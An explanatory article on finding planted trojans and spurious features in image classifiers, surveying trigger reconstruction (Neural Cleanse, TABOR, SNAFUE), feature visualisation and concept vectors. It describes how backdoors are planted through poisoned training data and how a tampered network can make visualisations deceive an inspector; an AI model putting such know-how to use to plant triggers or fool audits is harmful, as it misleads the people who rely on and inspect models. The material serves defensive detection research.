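# Interactive debugging of image classifiers for hidden trojans and spurious features

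## What are trojans and spurious features, and why do ordinary tests miss them?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "fracture". Developers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy on a test set of pictures that they kept out of the training, usually from the same source. A classifier can score well on that test and still have a serious fault. It may contain a trojan (or backdoor), a behaviour that an attacker planted so that a particular feature in a picture causes a wrong label of their choosing. It may also depend on a spurious feature, something that appeared with the label in the training pictures but has no meaningful connection to it, such as the snow behind a wolf. In interactive debugging, a person uses tools to search for such faults, examining evidence about the classifier, guessing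 what is wrong, and testing the guess on new pictures.

The need for this grew as more people used models that others had trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that training is so expensive that many users have a cloud provider do it, or download a trained model and adapt it. These users can run the model on test images but often see little or none of the data it was trained on, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme.

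### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and a colour picture has one grid each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A classifier therefore receives a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers.

These classifiers are neural networks, which process these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function φ. Gu and colleagues write this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the picture and aᵢ are the activations of layer i. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities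 that sum to one (scores of 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky" become 88% and 12%), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the correct labels on the training pictures. Nobody specifies which features of the picture should count, so the network can learn to use any feature that reduces the training error.

With the weights fixed, the gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the picture increases. Suppose the gradient of the "wolf" score is 0.02 at a pixel in the snow and 0.0001 at a pixel in the fur. Brightening the snow pixel by 10 units would raise the score by about 0.2, and doing the same to the fur pixel would raise it by about 0.001. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradient is a straight-line approximation to a highly nonlinear function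 around one particular picture.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient in two ways. The first was to display its size at each pixel as an image, which they called a saliency map. A saliency map (or feature attribution) scores how much each part of one input contributed to the output, and the gradient is one of several ways to compute the scores. The second was to start from a blank image and, keeping the network fixed, adjust the pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. Feature synthesis, which constructs an image to provoke a chosen response, grew out of this second use. The difference matters for debugging because, as Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) stress in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a method that analyses existing pictures can only reveal how the model treats features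 those pictures contain. A saliency map can therefore highlight a trigger only if somebody already has a picture with the trigger in it.

### A planted fault and an accidental one

Gu and colleagues trained a network containing a trojan to classify US traffic signs. They superimposed a small yellow square on some of the stop signs in the training photographs, changed the label of those pictures to "speed limit", and trained the network on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that sets off the trojan. "Stop sign" is the source class, the class whose pictures the attacker wants the network to get wrong, and "speed limit" is the target class, the wrong label the network gives them. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on unmarked signs, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with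 the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

Besides stickers, triggers can be visual styles spread over the whole image or everyday objects in the scene, and the twelve trojans that Casper and colleagues planted include both kinds. Some trojans work on a picture of anything, while others work only on pictures from one source class. Restricting a trojan to one source class takes extra work, because the network may otherwise learn that the sticker by itself means "speed limit". Reese and colleagues explain that the attacker prevents this by also putting the trigger on training pictures of other classes and leaving their labels correct. An investigator who tries the right sticker on the wrong kind of picture will then see nothing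 unusual.

Spurious features can arise without an attacker. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious signal as a feature that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. Their example is a hospital tag on a hand X-ray. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears on the X-rays of one age group, a network can use it to predict age. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

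*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) documents an accident of this kind in a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The researchers measured the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fracture above a randomly chosen non-fracture (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.78 on an ordinary test set. They then built harder test sets in which the fracture-free patients resembled the fracture patients. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76), but matching on symptoms and body mass index as well lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, about the level of guessing.

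Adebayo and colleagues cite this as a model that relied on the type of scanner, but the evidence does not fully establish this. A network could identify the scanner model from the X-ray perfectly (AUC 1.00), so the information was available. However, the hip-fracture model's performance collapsed only after matching on all the patient and hospital variables together, and the experiment did not isolate the scanner's share. The fault was not inevitable. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on an Australian hip-fracture model, which had twice as many training examples and used only a close-up of the joint. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, though fewer variables were available for matching.

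The other famous case is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then added visual explanations made with LIME, which greys out patches of an image in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the changes in the prediction. After seeing these, 25 students mentioned snow and only three trusted the classifier. The increase from 12 to 25 is large, although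 some of the improvement may not be due to the explanations, because there was no comparison group that simply looked at the same ten pictures again.

Inside a network, a trojan and a spurious feature are much the same thing, a strong link from a feature to a label it should not decide. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct and the pictures looked fairly natural, but a network trained on them leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Such weaknesses also arise without an attacker, as when adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a network label it "tennis ball". It seems to me that statistics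 alone cannot show that a hat should not count towards "cat", because that judgement depends on knowing what a cat is.

### Why the test score hides both

An accuracy test can miss a trojan. Suppose a trojaned classifier labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but mislabels every picture that contains the trigger. If none of the 10,000 pictures in a test set contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is 95%, the same as for a comparable model without the trojan. If ten of them do, the classifier gets those ten wrong and 95% of the other 9,990 right, which makes 94.9% overall. Nobody would notice that drop of 0.1 points, because accuracy typically varies by about 0.2 points depending on which 10,000 pictures happen to be in the test.

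Ordinary tests miss a spurious feature when it predicts the label in the test data as well as in the training data. Suppose a hospital's tag appears on 90% of X-rays from patients with a disease and 10% of X-rays from healthy people, in both sets of data. On a test set of 1,000 X-rays, half from each group, a classifier that ignores the bones and predicts "diseased" whenever it detects the tag gets 450 of each half right, for an accuracy of 90%. It scores higher than a classifier that uses only the bones and is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital where half of the X-rays in each group carry the tag, the classifier that uses the bones still scores 80%, while the one that uses the tag scores 50%.

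Ribeiro and colleagues found a very similar reversal in text classification. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had a test accuracy of 94.0%, and a version trained without many of the misleading words had 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first classifier was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%, so anyone who chose by test score would have deployed the one that did worse on the web pages.

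*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the way developers make test sets. They usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in the training set also appears in the test set. In a toy demonstration, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on a test set with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions varied. Collecting more data from the same source does not fix this, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

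### The debugging loop

Pictures that break the accidental link would expose the fault, but somebody first has to know which link to break. Debugging is a way to find it. A person looks at evidence, such as a batch of errors or a saliency map, and forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the classifier predicts "wolf" because of the snow. The person then tests this on new images, such as a husky on snow and a wolf on grass. If the labels follow the snow, the results support the hypothesis. If a husky on pale sand is also labeled "wolf", the person has to revise the hypothesis to something like "a light background at the bottom", which is closer to what the classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on.

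Embeddings make it easier to find suitable new pictures. An embedding is a list of numbers, often the activations of a late layer, that represents a picture so that similar pictures get similar lists. Badgeley and colleagues turned each hip X-ray into a list of 2,048 numbers. When they plotted the lists, the X-rays clustered by scanner, an early sign of a possible spurious feature.

CLIP is a model that embeds images and phrases in one shared space, so a person can compare an image with a description. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the same batch, as a chapter of *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains.

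*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, an interactive tool for finding a classifier's failures. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of the classifier's answers as right or wrong. For the next round, the tool blends the embedding of the description with the embeddings of the failures, so the search returns more pictures that resemble the mistakes. The user can reword the description as a pattern emerges. The aim is to find a slice, a group of images that share a describable property, on which the model does unusually badly. Users found that a strong ImageNet classifier associated kitchen countertops with "microwave" and witch hats with "cauldron", and made mistakes when the microwave or cauldron was missing.

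Nobody had planted those links, and searching real photographs was enough to find them. A trojan is harder to find this way. If its trigger is an arbitrary patch that only the attacker has seen, even five billion photographs may not include it, so the first clue has to come from the network itself.

### Why researchers plant faults

Suppose a tool highlights the background of an X-ray and its user concludes that the model depends on the scanner. With an ordinary model, there is no known correct answer to check this conclusion against. The user may have found a real fault or a harmless quirk, or the tool's highlighting may be misleading. Even Badgeley and colleagues, who had records of 19 patient and hospital variables, could not determine how much their model depended on each one.

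Researchers get around this by planting the fault themselves. Casper and colleagues argue that looking for a planted trojan is like looking for an unknown bug, except that the experimenter knows the right answer and can score what people or tools report. Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious features by adding artificial signals to training data, then used a measured score to confirm that the resulting models depended on them. They also kept normal models without that dependence, which let them count false alarms; without that count, a tool that reports a fault in every model would appear to work very well.

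Casper and colleagues caution that success on planted trojans is one piece of evidence about a tool, not a sufficient measure of its value. They describe trojans as particularly strongly learned associations. A fault that an experimenter has trained in until it works reliably may therefore be easier to find than a weak dependence learned by accident, in which case the scores would overstate how well the tools work. The experimenter also knows the right answer only for the planted fault. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout their programme, often because a detector had picked up a network's ordinary classification errors. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished network, added to the confusion because a patch that reliably changes the label looks much the same from outside whether an attacker trained it into the network or an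 optimiser found it afterwards.

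## How can a tool reconstruct a trigger nobody has seen?

Feature synthesis can reveal an unseen trigger because a trojaned network links that trigger to the target class. The method searches for an image that raises the target class's score, and if the search goes well, the image comes to resemble the trigger.

One of the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted makes a good test case. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and used a separate detector to find pictures containing a fork. They changed the labels of fork pictures to "cicada", affecting about one in every 1,500 training pictures, then trained the network for two more passes. The network then labeled 30.8% of validation pictures containing a fork as "cicada". ImageNet has no class for forks, so someone looking for the fault would find no hint of it in the list of labels or in pictures of real cicadas.

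### Climbing the gradient

The investigator first chooses an output to raise, here the score for "cicada". In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking pictures from the raw score than from the probability that softmax computes. The usual explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability of "cicada" just by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes.

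The search then starts from an image, often random noise, and follows the gradient in many small steps. Each step is x ← x + η∇s(x), where x is the image, ∇s(x) is the gradient of its cicada score s(x), and η sets the step size.

Without further constraints, this produces a very high score but an image that looks something like static, made up mostly of fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples and attribute them partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

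The remedy is to maximise s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the score, R measures how implausible the image is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared, a row of four pixels with the values 10, 10, 200, 200 has a penalty of 36,100, because only one neighbouring pair differs, by 190. The row 10, 200, 10, 200 contains the same values but has three such jumps, so its penalty is 108,300. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle, but it also discourages genuine edges. A fork is mostly edges, so a large λ could blur the tines together.

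Another constraint is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The score then keeps rising only for shapes that survive small movements, not for fine patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

Changing what the optimiser adjusts also helps. In the Fourier form, it adjusts the strengths of waves, from broad to fine, instead of individual pixels, and a rescaling gives all the frequencies equal energy. The highest-scoring images remain the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and so does the local maximum that the search is likely to reach. Another option is a pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The optimiser then adjusts the network's weights. Such networks tend to produce smooth, connected shapes.

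### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation applies this procedure to a single neuron. Casper and colleagues used it to draw a picture for the target class's output neuron. They also applied it to neurons in the second-to-last layer. To choose these, they ran validation pictures through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in that layer in turn. They then drew a picture for each of the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target score the most.

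In tests by Casper and colleagues, the inner neurons used in the indirect way were less useful than the output neuron. One of the ten inner neurons might turn out to be the neuron for forks, but a network may instead register a fork as a pattern across many neurons, and then none of the ten pictures has to show one. Single neurons can also respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

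Both insects and forks raise the output neuron's cicada score, so a search that maximises the score can end with a picture of wings, which satisfies the objective but reveals nothing about the trojan. Even when a neuron responds to only one kind of thing, a single optimised picture can mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The researchers then optimised several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which showed that the neuron responded mainly to fur. One of the real photographs that activated it was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

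### Searching for the smallest change that works

A trigger has to do more than raise a score on an empty canvas. It has to change the label of a picture that already shows something else. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built that requirement into the search. They describe a trigger by two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ gives the trigger's colours, and the mask m, with values between 0 and 1, says how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. Adding the trigger to a picture x gives

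x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where m is 0 the original pixel remains, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely. The search uses a set of clean pictures and minimises

L(f(x′), target class) + λ·|m|,

where f(x′) is the network's output, L is small when that output is the target class, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term looks for a trigger that works, and the second looks for a small one. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger changed the label of more than 99% of the clean pictures.

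The investigator does not know the target class in advance, so the method repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the masks. In a clean model, getting every picture classified as a "speed limit" sign should take a large change. If an attacker has trained the model to give that label to any picture with a yellow square, a change no bigger than the square is enough. To find unusually small masks, the method calculates an index for each class by dividing its mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, the median distance from it is 10, and the mask for one class covers 15. The index for that class is 45 / 14.8, or about 3. Wang, Yao and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a trojan when the mask is smaller than the median.

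The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals but did not always look like them. On a face-recognition model whose trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, the search found a pattern in the same place with a mask size of 171. On another model, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction had a mask size of 311, looked different and was in another part of the picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues say this is because a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the size penalty removes any pixels the trojan does not need. The search therefore recovers the smallest pattern the network reacts to, which may be of little help to someone who wants to know what trigger the attacker used.

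This problem is worse for the fork trojan. A real fork produced "cicada" in about three pictures out of ten, so a search that requires a 99% success rate has to find something more effective than a fork. The result may combine traces of the trigger with an ordinary adversarial pattern.

### What TABOR adds

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined how this kind of search goes wrong. They trained one clean and one trojaned classifier of traffic signs and sorted the misleading results by appearance. Some covered far too much of the picture, and some were scattered dots. Others were compact but covered the traffic sign, so the label changed because the sign was hidden. Still others covered the true trigger but extended well beyond it.

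TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults:

- For oversized triggers, it penalises the mask and any colour that the pattern has outside the mask.
- For scattered triggers, it penalises differences between neighbouring values, much as total variation does.
- For triggers that hide the object, it blacks out the masked area and requires the network to give the picture's correct label from what remains.
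- For triggers with superfluous parts, it shows the network the trigger alone and requires the target class.

Guo and colleagues also tested for outliers with a new score instead of mask size. The score adds the logarithms of the trigger's size and scatter, then subtracts the logarithms of three success rates: how often the trigger changes the label, how often the network is right once the trigger is cut out, and how often the important features alone produce the target class. A low score suggests a planted trigger. With natural logarithms, three success rates of 98% add only 0.06 to the score in total, while three of 50% add 2.08.

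These additions rest on assumptions about how attackers behave. Guo and colleagues restricted their study to geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of the picture, and the third penalty makes sense only if the trigger leaves the main object visible. A fork lying across a plate of food violates that assumption. Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's results on small triggers, then retuned it for their own trojans, but they thought the pictures it produced for those trojans looked essentially like random noise.

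Some triggers do not fit into a mask. A visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans spread over the whole scene, changes nearly every pixel, and changes them differently in each picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, constrained the activations instead of the pixels. They observed that pictures with a trigger tend to produce nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else they show. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a second network to transform clean pictures. The transformed pictures must stay close to the originals and produce similar values on a small set of neurons, and those values must lead to the target class.

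One test used 20 traffic-sign networks, ten of them with a trojan that responds to a slight warping of the image. TABOR classified ten of the 20 networks correctly, no better than chance, and FeatureRE classified 18 correctly. The test measured whether a tool can tell that a network contains a trojan, not whether a person could name the trigger by looking at the transformed pictures.

The mask-based search still fails on other kinds of trojan. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), Neural Cleanse missed both the trigger and the target class of a backdoor that activates only when several features occur together.

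### From pixels to objects

An adversarial patch is a small square that changes a classifier's label for any picture it is pasted into. The optimiser starts from random pixels and pastes the patch into many photographs at random positions, with random transformations. It adjusts the patch to raise the target class's average score, with a total-variation penalty to keep the patch smooth. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method fixes the patch's size instead of minimising it, and optimises the patch to work anywhere in the picture. This suits triggers such as forks, which can appear anywhere on a table. The patches are often hard to interpret, however. One that made a network mistake bees for flies contained fine, busy patterns and no recognisable object.

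Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, kept the pasting and replaced the pixels with a generator. They used BigGAN, a network that had learned to turn lists of numbers into realistic pictures. Its early layers hold values that correspond loosely to objects and textures, and its later layers turn these into pixels. The optimiser adds a change δ to the values inside the generator, which draws a patch. It pastes the patch into a photograph, calculates the classifier's error with respect to the target class, and traces the gradient back through the patch and the generator to δ. In symbols, it minimises

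average of L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target class) + R,

where A is the finished picture, C is the classifier, and the average runs over photographs x, transformations t and positions l. Since every change passes through the generator, the optimiser ends up altering things like colour, texture and shape, and has much less freedom to draw static.

R contains a total-variation penalty and three optional terms that disguise the patch. One rewards a realistic look, another rewards resemblance to some definite class, and the last penalises resemblance to the target class. These terms address the problem with visualising the output neuron, because they would steer a search for "cicada" away from insects and towards something else that produces the label.

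The generator did not weaken the patches, even though it rules out many images that would fool the classifier. The researchers compared seven versions of the method with 250 patches each, and the version that optimised pixels directly was the least effective at fooling the network. Perhaps the generator steers the search away from poor solutions. The effect also carried over to printed patches. The researchers printed ten of the best and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, and the network's average confidence in the target class was 31%, though it varied a great deal.

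A patch that fools the network may work through the coloured balls that a person sees in it, or through some faint pattern that nobody notices. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tested this with copy/paste attacks. Their patches for making the network mistake bees for flies showed coloured circles, so they guessed that any cluster of coloured circles would work, and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence that the picture showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly. This is good evidence for the guess, because the traffic light shares the circles with the patch but none of its hidden details. However, the published examples are the six bee pictures out of 50 in which the confidence rose most, so they make the method look more effective than it usually is.

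*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* introduced a variant that fine-tunes the generator so that it can produce any number of different patches for the same target. RFLA-Gen2, an entry in a 2024 competition, developed this variant further.

### Finding a real photograph instead

In the traffic-light test, a person had to look at the patches, think of a matching object and find a picture of it. Casper and colleagues automated those steps in SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings). Here is how it works on the fork trojan.

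1. SNAFUE synthesises a batch of patches with the BigGAN method, each optimised to produce "cicada", and uses ten of them.
2. It passes these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network under test and records the activations of the second-to-last layer as their embeddings.
3. It reduces the weight of activations on which the ten patches disagree. If an activation averages 2 across the patches with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the standard deviation is larger than the average, the weight is zero.
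4. It selects the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the network already ranks "cicada" among its ten likeliest classes.
5. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and keeps the ten that raise the confidence in "cicada" the most.

CLIP embeddings would retrieve images that resemble the patches by a standard closer to a person's, while embeddings from the network under test retrieve images that the network represents as similar to the patches. This matters because a trojan makes the network represent unlike things as similar. If the synthetic patches produce the same activations as a fork, photographs of forks should rank highly even when the patches look nothing like forks to a person.

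The filter in step 4 is meant to remove real cicadas, but it may also remove the clearest forks, because this network misclassifies some forks as cicadas. Enough fork-like images still remained for most survey participants to choose the right answer.

SNAFUE needs no human until the end, which makes broad searches possible. It reproduced all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of from earlier work, and it also found new faults. For instance, pasting a cat onto an image of an envelope made a network label the image "carton".

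SNAFUE cannot find a feature that is missing from its collection of natural images, and it can miss one that is there. When the researchers added the triggers of their four patch trojans to the collection, SNAFUE placed the trigger among its ten final images in only two cases. Sometimes it returned images that closely resembled the target class, such as African elephants that made the classifier label a hippopotamus an "Indian elephant". At other times the ten images had no obvious feature in common, or had too many. One set shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

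Natural images are also less effective than the synthetic patches they replace. In 100 attacks that tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures. Only one of the 1,000 natural images that SNAFUE chose to replace them worked that often. Either the search missed better images or the synthetic patches contained something that no photograph in the collection had.

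### Legible or faithful?

Every method here restricts the images that the search may return, some more severely than others. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum that starts with no restrictions, which produces an adversarial pattern. Next come random transformations and penalties on fine detail, then generators that have learned what pictures look like, and finally searches through real photographs.

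An unrestricted pattern is faithful in a narrow sense, because the network responds to it and nothing else shaped it. But it looks like static, so it doesn't help a person find what causes the "cicada" prediction. A generator produces recognisable images, but their contents may come from the generator rather than the classifier. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, where forks appear beside food but have no class of their own. If BigGAN draws forks badly, it can hide a fork trigger. It can also suggest a false trigger by turning a vague metallic texture into a complete spoon, because it has learned to draw spoons.

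The fork trojan shows how much the results depend on such choices. When people chose from eight options, 98% picked "fork" after seeing patches made by altering BigGAN's internal values, but only 1% did after seeing patches the fine-tuned generator made for the same trojan in the same classifier. Someone who ran only the second tool would probably have missed the trojan, and the pictures would not have shown that anything was missing. It is therefore safer to run several tools with different restrictions and look for features that recur.

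Casper, Nadeau and colleagues expected their method to improve with better generators, and diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, are much better than BigGAN. DEXTER, a 2025 system, optimises a text prompt until the pictures a diffusion model makes from it strongly activate the classifier. These pictures are easier to read, and the prompt describes them in words. But it is still unclear how much of a picture comes from the classifier, because a stronger generator fills in more by itself. Searching through text prompts also limits the tool to triggers that a prompt can describe, which is a serious problem if the trigger is an arbitrary patch of colours.

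### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make feature visualisation display almost anything. Their first method adds a few units to the network. For example, a new unit can copy a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to donuts during feature visualisation, so the investigator sees a donut. A small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images controls the switch. The switch is easy to build because visualisation starts from noise and looks unnatural at every step, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. The researchers used this method to give every unit in the last layer a false picture, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

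Geirhos and colleagues think such deception may rarely be plausible in practice. Trojans are the exception, since a trojan already implies an attacker who may control the whole training process. The extra units change the network's design, so an inspector who knows the standard design might notice them. It is unclear whether the same switch would work against adversarial patches, because those searches feed the network images that are mostly real photographs.

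Their second experiment used a network that nobody had tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the match between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the match between photographs of different classes. The visualisations' scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. The late layers arguably matter most for debugging because they hold the features closest to the label, but the result gives good reason to doubt that these visualisations show how the network processes photographs.

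At best, feature visualisation finds the images on which a unit responds most and least, along with the strength of those two responses. Two cicada detectors could both respond most strongly, at 1, to the same picture of a wing and least, at 0, to the same grey square, while one responds at 0.9 to forks and the other at 0.05. Their visualisations would be identical, even though only the first has the fault. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, any rule for predicting a unit's responses from these extremes can be wrong by at least half of the unit's range. Assuming that the unit is monotonic or made of straight-line pieces does not help.

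Innocent-looking visualisations therefore cannot show that a network is clean. The theorem matters less to someone who uses them to form a guess, because the guess can be tested without them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring, not for confirming. Someone who suspects forks can paste photographs of forks into other pictures and count how often the network outputs "cicada". The test needs enough pictures to be reliable. If pasted forks worked as often as the forks in the validation pictures, a test on three pictures would miss the trojan about a third of the time, and a test on ten would miss it about 2.5% of the time.

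## How can a person ask a classifier which concepts it relies on?

Someone who suspects that a classifier associates forks with cicadas can also test this inside the network. If a direction in the activations represents "fork", the investigator can calculate whether moving along it raises the score for "cicada". Finding such a direction is the hard part. In older methods the investigator defines the concept with example pictures, and in newer ones with a typed phrase. In other methods, software proposes features and people decide which ones the classifier should use.

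### A concept as a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activations at one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For example, if a layer had only two neurons, and the striped pictures clustered around (5, 2) and the random ones around (1, 2), the boundary would be the line where the first activation equals 3, and the CAV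 would be (1, 0).

The investigator then measures how the class score changes along that direction. For a zebra picture x with activations a, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where h computes the zebra score from the activations and v is the CAV. This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a little way along v. Gradient-based saliency maps use the same calculus, but on single pixels, which don't correspond to anything a person would name.

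The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. A concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

A network can represent a concept without using it. An accurate linear classifier shows only that the activations contain information about stripes, much as the network of Badgeley and colleagues could identify the X-ray scanner. The derivative measures how sensitive the label's score is to the concept.

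Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" despite its high score for zebras. An investigator can also replace the random pictures with related concepts to find out which matters most, for instance by training stripes against dots and mesh to compare textures.

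A person can test a concept that is not one of the network's classes, and a few pictures of it can be enough. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried did. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

The TCAV paper checked its scores against a known answer by adding captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then training four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each had relied on the words. For cabs, the networks did well without captions, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose as the captions became less reliable. People who judged such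 networks from saliency maps did little better than guessing. The agreement between TCAV scores and accuracy is encouraging, but these two concepts were unusually easy to tell apart because printed words look so different from the objects in the photographs.

An expert might use the scores to identify what to correct in a model. For example, one model graded a diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the model often graded mild cases as 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

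### When the vector stands for something else

All of this depends on the vector matching its label, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier to detect horses from a network's activations. They then labelled pictures without horses that it had misclassified as "horse", and trained a second classifier on them. Because the second classifier was trained without any pictures of horses, it could only learn things that tend to accompany or resemble them. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

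The vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. A vector labelled "horse" may therefore point largely towards fields and fences. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking which parts of a picture drive the detector instead of trusting its accuracy.

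Related concepts can also become entangled in one vector. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". When every colour was equally likely with every shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for that class across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes in the data, "red" also scored high. They consider this score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use colour.

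That argument doesn't rule out a network that recognises striped triangles of every colour but gives the red ones a higher score. A striped red square would be a better test, since the data contained none.

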